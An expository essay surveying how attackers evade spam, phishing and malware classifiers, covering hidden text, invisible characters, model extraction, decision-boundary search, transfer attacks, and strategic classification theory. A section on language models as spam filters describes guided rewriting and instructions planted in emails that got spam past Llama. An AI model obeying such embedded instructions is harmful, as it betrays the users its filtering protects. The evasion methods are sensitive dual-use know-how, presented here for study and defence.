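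Graham's filter gives a new spelling a nearly neutral score of 0.4. The score rises as the filter sees the spelling in more spam, because legitimate senders have no reason to use it. In Graham's example, an obscene word spelled with a zero soon becomes much stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. A disguised spelling therefore helps a spammer only until the filter has seen enough examples of it, but spammers can disguise the same word in many ways.

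Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested how such changes affect newer classifiers. They trained five types of classifier on phishing and legitimate emails, then used published attack programs to alter 498 phishing emails character by character. The most damaging program reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier from 88 to 3 percent. It had full access to the classifier and changed about 30 percent of the words, so many of the emails must have looked odd to a reader. A program that imitated typing errors and changed about 6 percent of the words reduced accuracy only to 81 percent.

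Kulal and colleagues also trained versions of the classifiers on text that had gone through a spelling corrector and a program that separates words run together. When they applied the same corrections to emails that had fooled the logistic regression, it recognized 94 percent of them as phishing, compared with 16 percent after ordinary text cleaning alone. One of the other classifiers recognized only 47 percent with the corrections. The attack programs did not account for these corrections, so an attacker who expected them might do better.

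Products on the market have the same weakness. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three messaging apps with spam filters, three online spam-detection services and several openly available models. They sent real text messages from a new SIM card, so that the sender's history could not affect the result, and used only alterations that survived delivery. Every system missed more than 5 percent of unaltered spam and was vulnerable to altered messages. The researchers' own models, when trained on altered spam, resisted similar alterations almost completely but remained much weaker against lookalike letters, which have different character codes from the letters they replace.

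Misspellings make a spam message harder to read and less convincing. Spammers can avoid this by inserting an invisible character into a word, which splits it in two for the filter but leaves it looking normal to the reader.

### Hidden text in real phishing emails

Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, estimated how common these methods are outside the laboratory. They examined 386 phishing emails by hand, all of which people had reported to a French organization in 2024. Senders had hidden meaningful text, such as news articles or passages from Wikipedia, in 15.3 percent of the emails and strings of random characters in 15.1 percent. Only 4.2 percent split words with invisible formatting code, and one email used lookalike letters. The most common method, in 47 percent, was to put the message in an image, which leaves a word-based filter with few words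 to score.

Spammers often hide text in their emails, but when Dalmiere and colleagues ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, they found no significant link between hidden text and a lower spam score. Putting the text in an image and storing it in an encoded form that a filter has to decode first were each associated with lower scores, while badly formed code was associated with higher ones. These are correlations for one version of one filter, so hidden text may still work against others.

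Spammers still use these methods. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, collected 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and had to strip out invisible text to analyze what recipients saw. In one example, a button read "Download SSA Document" on the screen, but its code had the digits 33191 between the visible letters.

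In July 2026 Barracuda, a company that sells email filters, reported more than a million phishing attacks since April that contained hidden harmless text. The visible part of these emails promised rewards, points or gift cards that were about to expire. The hidden part contained stories, small talk or project notes that repeated words such as "puppy", "training" and "notes" to outweigh "rewards" and "expires". The senders improved on the good-word attack of 2004 by hiding the added words from the recipient. They hid the text in several ways at once, so that if a security program exposed one, the others would still work.

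Barracuda counted only the attacks it detected. The company doesn't say how many such emails got past its filter or anyone else's, and it didn't compare the same emails with and without the hidden text. The count is therefore good evidence that the method is popular with senders, but it doesn't show how often the method evades filters.

In September 2026, Microsoft, which also sells email protection, described a campaign that disguised words. Its researchers had been looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants, which attackers can write in characters that computers process but screens usually don't show. Instead they found ordinary-looking offers of business loans in which a single invisible character split words such as "funding" into "fun" and "ding". Their search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37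 million messages on February 26, nearly stopped on weekends, and used the characters heavily until mid-May.

Splitting a word can also cause errors in a classifier that doesn't match exact words. Modern language models divide text into familiar pieces before processing it, and an invisible character in the middle of "funding" can turn one familiar piece into several unusual ones. A filter can avoid this problem by deleting such characters first or by extracting the text from an image of the displayed message.

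According to Microsoft, its product flagged over 99 percent of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. The other signals included the reputation of the sender, the network address, the links and the domain, as well as sender authentication, checks for imitated brands, and machine-learned spam and phishing classifiers. Changing the spelling of "funding" doesn't affect most of these. Microsoft doesn't say how much each signal contributed, so its figure doesn't show whether a text-only classifier would have failed. It also doesn't say how many of the remaining messages reached an inbox. One percent of the peak day's volume would be about 24,000 messages.

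The disguise also created a new signal, because ordinary email almost never contains these characters except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Once Microsoft had excluded the flags, the characters became a reliable sign of this campaign, much as the obscene word spelled with a zero had been a sign of spam for Graham. The senders stopped using the characters but continued the campaign.

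### Language models as spam filters

A large language model can classify an email as spam or not from an instruction alone, without training on examples of spam. It uses the meaning of whole sentences, so it should be harder to fool with a list of good words or a few misspellings, and experiments partly confirm this.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, to detect spam in two public collections of messages. An earlier attack method, which introduces typos, swaps in synonyms or paraphrases without guidance, changed the decision for at most 1 percent of the spam that the models had caught.

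The researchers then had language models rewrite each message with feedback from the detector, for up to eight rounds. In the more elaborate version, one model explained why the detector had flagged the message, another turned the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrote the text. Another model checked that the result was still similar to the original. Across the two versions and the two collections, the rewriting got 25 to 52 percent of the spam past GPT-4o and 61 to 75 percent past Llama. Unguided paraphrasing had failed against the same models, so the guidance made the difference. Language models evidently also rely on features of the wording that a sender can change while keeping roughly the same message.

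Some of these successes may not be useful to a spammer. When the researchers read the rewritten messages, they found that many of those the simpler version produced against Llama were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, although the model that checked for similarity had accepted them. Graham predicted in 2002 that filters would force spammers toward messages with hardly any sales pitch, such as a short greeting and a link, and that fewer people would respond to them. Deleting the pitch is easy, but if it also reduces sales, evading the filter this way is expensive for the spammer.

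Unlike word-counting filters, language models can also be fooled by text in an email that they treat as an instruction. In experiments by Sultana and colleagues, such text got 38 and 67 percent of the spam in the two collections past Llama but less than 1 percent past GPT-4o. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o's training to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in the message. Hidden text is a problem even without instructions. Barracuda warns that language models often process an email's raw code without distinguishing the parts the recipient can't see, so a hidden story about a puppy can affect how they classify the whole email.

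*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 reached up to 95 percent accuracy on phishing emails but were vulnerable to guided rewriting, inserted instructions and translation. Translation caused a different kind of failure from the other two. When the emails were in Bangla instead of English, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all of the phishing, up from 89 percent, but wrongly flagged 31 percent of legitimate emails, up from 2 percent. These false alarms made the filter much less usable for people who write in Bangla.

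All these models are at least a year old, so the results are little guide to how easily spammers could fool the newest ones. The cost of the attack may be a more lasting obstacle. Sultana and colleagues spent between 1.5 and 7 cents per message on rewriting with GPT-4o. That expense is negligible for a spammer who can send one successful text to a million people. But if the filter learns to recognize each text after a few copies, the spammer needs a new one for nearly every recipient, and a million rewrites would cost $15,000 to $70,000. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million, so each response would cost at least $1,000. Generic padding like the stories in Barracuda's emails is much cheaper, because a model can write it in bulk without any feedback from the filter.

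## How attackers find out what a classifier relies on

To game a classifier, an attacker has to find out which features affect its output and by how much. Some attackers can read the model itself, while others see only its scores or only its decisions. Some never query it and practice on a similar model instead.

### Reading the model itself

Anyone can inspect software that runs on their own computer, including a classifier. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues examined the phishing-page classifier in Google's Chrome browser. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Chrome treated a page that scored below 0.5 as legitimate and sent the address of any other page to Google's servers for a second check, so a phishing page that scored below 0.5 also avoided the second check.

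The researchers could read the weights of the 2,130 scoring rules in Google's classifier from the computer's memory. Google hid the names of the classifier's 1,009 features by replacing them with hashes, codes that are easy to compute from a text but can't be turned back into it. But most of the features were ordinary words or parts of web addresses, so the researchers could guess them. They hashed large collections of text and addresses and looked for matches, which identified 815 features and fully explained 84.8 percent of the rules.

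Liang and colleagues then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all of them got past the classifier. Removing at most five incriminating features from a page was enough. Adding innocent words or phrases also worked, with an average of 3.7 additions per page. In one case, six additions lowered the score of a fake bank login page from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Adding text in the same color as the background disguises a phishing page without making it less useful or less convincing. Google's developers had argued, about a related classifier on their servers, that nobody could do this. Chrome separately checked addresses against Google's blacklists, so the disguise would not have helped a page that was already listed.

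The antivirus product CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had worked out some of the features the network relied on, and that strings of text copied from a video game made malicious programs look harmless to it. An attacker only had to append the strings to the file, which left the malicious code unchanged. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90 percent of the 384 malicious programs that Skylight altered.

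The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that the bypass worked about 85 percent of the time, and 50 percent in Cylance's own tests. It links the flaw to an unusual part of the design meant to recognize known good software. BlackBerry, Cylance's parent company, objected to Skylight's term "universal bypass" in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), arguing that the method got past only one component of the product, and only in certain circumstances.

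Cylance released a fix three days after the announcement. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry also asked an outside laboratory to test the new version. CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to discover, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised makers of security products to keep using older methods, such as signatures of known malicious files, alongside machine learning.

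### Reconstructing a model from its scores

A company can instead keep its classifier on its own servers and only answer queries. In a model extraction attack, someone uses the answers to build a copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take when the answers include scores. For a logistic regression with d features x₁ to x_d, weights w₁ to w_d and a constant β, the score p satisfies

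ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + β

Each query gives the attacker one equation of this kind. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for all of them.

Suppose a spam filter uses logistic regression with two features, the number of links and the number of words in capitals. It gives an empty message a score of 0.119, a message with one link 0.5, and a message with one capitalized word 0.269. The log-odds of these scores are −2, 0 and −1. An attacker can therefore work out the whole filter from three queries, because the constant must be −2, each link adds 2, and each capitalized word adds 1.

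Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's, then extracted copies that agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Copying two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the second copy took two and a half minutes. Copying two decision trees at BigML required a different method and took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. BigML's prices started at between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription. When the researchers ignored the models' confidence scores and used only their decisions, they could still make copies that agreed with the originals on over 99 percent of inputs, but some of these took up to 100 times as many queries.

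*Caliber* (2026) notes that commercial language models and specialized classifiers still return scores, and that a provider can't reliably distinguish extraction from heavy legitimate use.

Explanations of a classifier's decisions can reveal more than its scores. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Otto and others that a single such explanation can reveal all the weights of a linear classifier. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the suggested change gives the relative weights. The endpoint of the change shows where the boundary lies.

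In a case from 2019, a spam filter's scores leaked through returned mail. Proofpoint, which sells email filters, recorded spam scores in message headers for its customers. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return the message to the sender with the scores still attached. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier and use it to write malicious emails that scored well.

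Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low. It explains that the leaked score was an intermediate one that did not directly decide what to block, that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also use a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint recommended that customers stop mail to nonexistent addresses before it reaches their servers, and told them how to leave the scores out of the headers. Frequent updates help only if they change the weights the attacker has learned, and Proofpoint doesn't say how quickly those change. Neither document reports how much spam the method got through.

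### Working from yes-or-no answers

A spammer who sees only whether a test message arrives can search for the decision boundary. Soon after the first good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries such a search needs and named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker needs only one message that gets through with close to the smallest possible change from the one they want to send, not a copy of the classifier.

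Let xᵃ be the message the spammer would most like to send, and let aᵢ be the cost of changing feature i by one unit, which is its forging cost. The cost of sending some other message x instead is

a(x) = a₁·|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + a₂·|x₂ − x₂ᵃ| + … + aₙ·|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

The minimum cost is the lowest a(x) among messages the filter delivers. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message and can test any others. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the attacker can always find a minimum-cost message with a polynomial number of queries. Such a number grows like a fixed power of the number of features instead of, say, doubling with each added feature. If the attacker can only get within a factor k of the minimum cost, the classifier is k-learnable.

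For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the attacker first changes the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time, until the decision flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, which becomes the unit for measuring the others. By adjusting that feature, the attacker finds a delivered message that is almost exactly one unit below the threshold. The attacker then runs a line search on each other feature, making larger and larger changes to it until the filter blocks the message, then narrowing down the point where the decision flips. The smaller the change needed, the greater the feature's weight.

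Suppose the decision flips when feature P rises by 0.5 or when feature Q rises by 4. Their weights are then 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/4 = 0.25. If changing P costs $10 per unit and changing Q costs $1, flipping the decision costs $5 with P and $4 with Q, so the spammer should change only Q, even though P has eight times the weight. In general, the best feature to change is the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost per unit, and Lowd and Meek prove that this method can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker wants.

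Spam filters mostly use Boolean features, such as whether a word is present. With such features, a single change is rarely enough to alter the decision, and even determining whether a particular word can ever affect it is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But Lowd and Meek prove that if every added or removed word counts equally, the attacker can get the spam delivered with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a delivered message, treats its differences from the spam as changes, and reduces their number by undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with one. The attacker stops when neither is possible without getting the message blocked. If there were a deliverable message with fewer than half as many changes, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined,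 so the attacker could still make a replacement.

Lowd and Meek tried this search on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on the same mail as in their good-word study. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
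| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the searches came within 17 percent of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50 percent. The table leaves out runs that could not start because no exchange of words in the body of the email changed the decision. These made up 16 percent of runs for naive Bayes and 28 percent for maximum entropy. Each query represents an email sent to a test account, so even 9,000 is a lot for one advertisement. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, and they point out that knowledge of how spam filters work can reduce the number of queries considerably. They leave open whether the method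 would work against a filter that is often retrained.

Newer attacks on image classifiers use the same kind of measurement. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes methods that search for the direction in which an image is closest to the classifier's decision boundary. The first of these attacks took random steps along the boundary and needed a great many queries. Later ones estimate which way the boundary faces, though this can also take many queries.

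Copying an entire neural network from its decisions alone is harder. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that a method presented as polynomial-time at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2025 doesn't always run that fast. The method may have to find inputs at which a neuron switches between active and inactive. Some neurons almost never switch, and observing a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose recovering the missing information from deeper layers instead.

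### Practicing on a similar model

An attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Biggio and Roli call this a gray-box attack when the attacker knows what kind of features the target uses but has to collect similar training data. With enough such data, the attacker can train the substitute without querying the target.

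Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often such attacks on one model also work on another. They trained several types of classifier on images of handwritten digits and altered the images to fool one model at a time. When they trained logistic regressions on separate sets of digits, over 94 percent of the images that fooled one also fooled another. For neural networks the figure was at least 49 percent. Images made to fool a logistic regression also fooled a decision tree 87 percent of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool with images made for other types of model, and in one combination it misclassified fewer than 1 percent of them.

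They also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, without knowing what type of model either company used. They trained a substitute model on the target's outputs for 800 queries, then altered inputs to fool the substitute. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96 percent of these inputs and the Google classifier 89 percent.

Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer from a model trained on a large and varied collection of images. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an attack on a commercial image classifier in which only 18 percent of the examples aimed at a particular wrong answer transferred. This matters less for spam because a filter has only two possible answers, so any mistake about a spam email is the one the spammer wants.

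More recent attacks use a substitute model to choose which queries to make. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes one such attack on a commercial text classifier, whose answer flipped after 120 queries out of a budget of 600. This is a single example chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) allowed 500 queries in its extraction experiments and warns that a copy's accuracy can't be separated from the number of queries used to make it.

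### Does secrecy protect a classifier?

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. A good cipher meets this standard because its key is random, its output doesn't reveal the key, and users can replace the key in seconds. A classifier has no equivalent of a key, because its answers gradually reveal its weights and retraining it on similar data may produce similar weights.

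The case for secrecy is that it makes attacks take more effort. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) mention that Fair Isaac, which produces an American credit score, keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder, and that Google keeps changing its secret search ranking for the same reason. The experiments above support this. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers typically needed at least 9,000 test messages, whereas Liang and colleagues, who had most of Chrome's rules, could calculate which changes would work. But in the phishing experiment by Allagan and colleagues, limiting the number of tries gave little protection because so few changes were needed.

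Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that secrecy can also harm the firm that relies on it. They study a lender that expects applicants to inflate their features and sets a stricter rule to compensate. Let f be this rule and f̂ the applicants' best guess at it, based on decisions they have seen. The "price of opacity" is the additional error that secrecy causes:

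price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The first term is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

If people misjudge a classifier's threshold even slightly, the classifier can make many wrong decisions. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 60, and every applicant can inflate their score by up to 20 points. The bank sets the bar at 80, which only qualified applicants can reach. If the bar is public, every decision is correct. If it is secret and applicants think it is 79, qualified applicants inflate their scores only to 79, and the bank wrongly refuses everyone whose true score is between 60 and 80. If they think it is 81, the bank wrongly refuses only those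 between 60 and 61, who give up because they can't reach 81, while those between 61 and 81 inflate their scores more than they need to.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the lender's error rate whenever the share of applicants whose outcome depends on secrecy is more than twice the error rate under disclosure. They simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the lender refused about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under disclosure. This puts people with few contacts on the site at a disadvantage.

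These results assume that honest applicants inflate their features too, and that the lender sets its rule as if everyone knew it. Secrecy can also reduce a classifier's errors. In this model, secrecy changes outcomes only by making the lender refuse some applicants it would accept if the rule were public. That increases the lender's errors if most of those applicants are qualified. But if spammers adapt to a spam filter and ordinary senders don't, the only messages affected are spam that would have been delivered under a public rule, so secrecy can only reduce the filter's errors.

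### When disclosure changes behavior for the better

Wang and colleagues find a different reason to publish a rule, even one that anyone can game. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants but can't observe talent. It can observe education, a causal feature that makes any worker more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. It also uses a second feature, such as wearing glasses, that is only correlated with talent and is very easy to fake. Nobody fakes this feature if the firm keeps its use secret, but everybody does if the firm reveals it, which makes the feature useless.

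The following numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. There are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the wage is $10. A talented worker produces $15 of output and an untalented worker produces none, while education adds $5 to the output of either. About glasses, 80 percent of talented applicants and 20 percent of untalented applicants wear them. Education costs a talented applicant $5 and an untalented applicant $12.

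Under secrecy, the firm hires the 50 applicants who wear glasses, 40 of whom are talented. They produce $600 and cost $500 in wages, for a profit of $100. Nobody gets an education, because a talented applicant already has an 80 percent chance of being hired, and raising it to 100 percent would be worth only $2, less than the $5 an education costs. Under disclosure, everyone wears glasses, so talented applicants need an education to stand out. The others don't get one because it would cost them more than the wage. The firm hires the 50 educated applicants, who produce $1,000, and its profit rises to $500. The applicants are worse off, since a talented one now gains $5 after paying for education, down from an average of $8.

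Disclosure doesn't always help the firm. If it leaves everyone's decision about education unchanged, the firm is at best no better off, because it has given up useful evidence and gained nothing in return. If both groups respond by getting an education, the firm can no longer tell them apart, and disclosure helps only if education adds enough to their productivity.

Wang and colleagues assume that applicants never discover the hidden feature, which favors secrecy. The cases of Chrome, Cylance and Proofpoint suggest that this assumption is often too optimistic, and if the feature leaks, secrecy is worth less to the firm than in their model. But their argument for disclosure also depends on a causal feature that the firm can observe and that good applicants can improve more easily than bad ones. The text of an email has no such feature, so publishing a word filter's weights would show spammers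 what to change without giving them a reason to send mail that people want.

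## Gaming, improvement and causal features

Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects know the rule and can spend effort or money to adapt to it. The original theory treats all adaptation as gaming. Later researchers added causal models, in which a person who adapts may also improve, and asked whether a classifier that relies on causal features is harder to game.

### The strategic classification model

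Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a party that classifies people and the people it classifies. The first party publishes a rule f that gives each input either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features x then moves to the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a rejected person moves if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach. Everyone else stays put. The classifying party wants its decisions to match the labels people had before they moved.

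Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads. If each book costs 0.05 on the scale above, parents will buy up to 39 books to get a child admitted, so a school that wants children from homes that already had at least 100 books should require 139.

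This calculation requires the school to know what books cost and the parents to know the rule. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) reports that most of the literature makes both assumptions, and calls the assumption that people know the rule far from the truth.

The model also assumes that labels never change. That is reasonable when someone acquires books without reading them, but not when a student responds to an entrance exam by studying.

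### Adaptation as an intervention

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) allow people's actions to change their labels. In their model, every variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other functions as they were, so it can change the variable's effects but not its causes. A person who adapts to a classifier intervenes on their own features. Their new label is the one they would have had, with the same noise, if their features had been x′ instead of x.

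Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to pass the screen will improve. If contributing doesn't build skill and skilled programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will leave applicants as skilled as before. Past data would show that contributors are more skilled in either case.

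The improvement that a rule f brings about is the change in the average label Y:

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y before]

Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivizes improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Even a rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivizing gaming, because its I(f) is zero. Since I(f) is an average, a rule can count as incentivizing improvement even if many people game it. Miller and colleagues therefore also define improvement separately for people with given features.

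### How a non-causal feature can bring improvement

It is tempting to conclude that rules based on causal features lead to improvement and all others lead to gaming. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables:

X = U₁
Y = X + U₂
Z = Y + U₃

The U's are independent noise. X causes the label Y, and Z is an effect of Y. In the hiring case, X could be practice, Y skill and Z open-source contributions. The company scores each applicant using only the non-causal feature Z, with the rule f(z) = z.

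An applicant who raises x by a and z by b pays

½ · (C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ set the cost of changing each feature alone. C₁₂ describes how the two changes affect each other's cost. If C₁₂ is negative, making both changes together costs less than making them separately, perhaps because practice makes it easier to contribute.

Let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75. The applicant gains b from the higher score, so they choose a and b to maximize b minus the cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

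1.25a − 0.75b = 0
−0.75a + 1.25b = 1

The solution is a = 0.75 and b = 1.25, so the applicant raises x by 0.75 and z by 1.25. Since Y equals X plus noise, the label rises by 0.75. The score rises by 1.25, and subtracting 0.625 for making these changes leaves a net gain of 0.625. Practicing is worthwhile even though the company never looks at it, because changing only z would yield a net gain of at most 0.4, reached by raising z by 0.8.

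Other costs produce different behavior under the same rule and the same causal relations:

| Costs | Change in x | Change in z | Change in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25, C₁₂ = −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25, C₁₂ = +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

In the last row, contributing competes with practice, so the applicant practices less and becomes less skilled. A company that wants to predict how applicants will respond needs to know how much effort each activity takes, as well as what causes skill.

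### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Suppose a company wants a rule that makes people improve. It has data on features and labels, and it knows how difficult or expensive each change would be. Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that could always find such a rule, or correctly report that none exists, could also be used to work out which variables cause which.

The proof starts with a diagram that shows which variables are directly connected but not which way the causation runs. For the connection between contributions and skill, suppose that skill is the label and that people can change their contributions without effort, while any other change takes more effort than it is worth. The procedure must then find a rule that brings improvement if contributions cause skill, and report failure if skill causes contributions, since no such rule exists in that case. The result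 therefore shows which way the causation runs, and repeating the test for each connection completes the diagram. Data from passive observation generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure would need causal knowledge from another source.

The theorem assumes that no variable causes itself through a loop and that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. It also assumes that people can always raise the average of an effect by changing its cause in some way. This is true in many models with additive noise, but not in every model. For example, if Y is X multiplied by noise that averages zero, changing X changes how much Y varies but leaves its average at zero.

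Miller and colleagues stress that these "are not hardness results per se", because a company can get causal knowledge from experiments. It can run some of those experiments through the classifier itself. Podimata describes work by Shavit and others in which the decision-maker tries different rules and observes how people's outcomes change. Bechavod and others showed that repeatedly retraining on the behavior of people who adapt can reveal which features are causal. Both results are for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a category.

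Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by assuming that a change costs nothing unless it improves the label, and that larger improvements cost more. Miller and colleagues show that constructing such a cost function from data requires the same causal knowledge. The assumption also fits face login badly, because a silicone mask is expensive to make but doesn't improve the label.

### How adaptation changes the data

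*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) examines accuracy rather than improvement. It shows that the effect of adaptation on accuracy depends on whether people change causal or non-causal features.

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants and knows one yes-or-no feature of each. Of the 50 with "yes", 80 percent would repay a loan, compared with 20 percent of the 50 with "no". The bank lends to those with "yes", so everyone with "no" changes it to "yes".

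All 100 applicants now have "yes". If the feature is non-causal, nobody's ability to repay has changed, so only 50 of them would repay. Both the distribution of the feature and its relation to the label have changed. If the feature is causal, those who switched are now as likely to repay as those who had "yes" all along, so 80 of the 100 would repay. Only the distribution of the feature has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift, and the bank's rule is as reliable as before. This holds only if the feature is independent of the causes the bank can't observe. If the applicants who originally had "yes" also tended to have wealthy families, for example, those who switched would repay less often than they do.

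An advantage of non-causal features is that the bank can use its old data to calculate how they will relate to outcomes after people change them, if it knows how hard they are to change. When people change causal features, they may move to values that were rare in the old data, so the bank knows little about their likely outcomes. If the bank uses only causal features, it also loses what the other features could tell it about unobserved causes.

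Horowitz and Rosenfeld built a training method that uses both kinds of feature and tested it on card fraud and review spam.

| Method | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Training that expects gaming but ignores changes in the label | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Training that expects both | 86.6% | 92.4% |

The experiments used real data but simulated how users adapted. The researchers chose which features to treat as causal and trained a separate model to supply the true label after each change. In the spam data, they also altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped within the normal range but hurt beyond it. As a result, the method that ignored changes in the label moved 7.2 percent of users from a good label to a bad one. The results show that the proposed method works in this simulation, but they are no evidence that editing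 a real spam message can make it stop being spam.

### When a causal classifier makes no errors

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. Under certain conditions, a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have adapted, and this remains true if they become willing to put more resources into adapting.

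Suppose everyone who earns at least $40,000 repays their loan and nobody who earns under $30,000 does. Between those incomes, repayment depends on whether the applicant's family can help, which the bank can't see. Education is correlated with family wealth, so it would help the bank predict repayment, but in this example it doesn't cause repayment. The bank ignores education and lends only to applicants who earn at least $40,000.

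If applicants are willing and able to raise their income by $10,000, everyone in the uncertain range reaches $40,000 and repays. Those still below the bar would all have defaulted, so every decision is correct. If applicants can raise their income by $20,000, some who started below $30,000 also reach the bar and repay. But if they can raise it by only $5,000, those who earn between $30,000 and $35,000 stay below the bar, and the bank wrongly refuses the ones whose families would have helped.

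The theorem requires that causal features and the hidden factor together fully determine the label, and that moving a causal feature in the good direction never makes the label worse. Everyone in the uncertain range must be able and willing to make a limited change that gets them out of it. Larger changes must also take more effort, with size measured by a standard mathematical distance.

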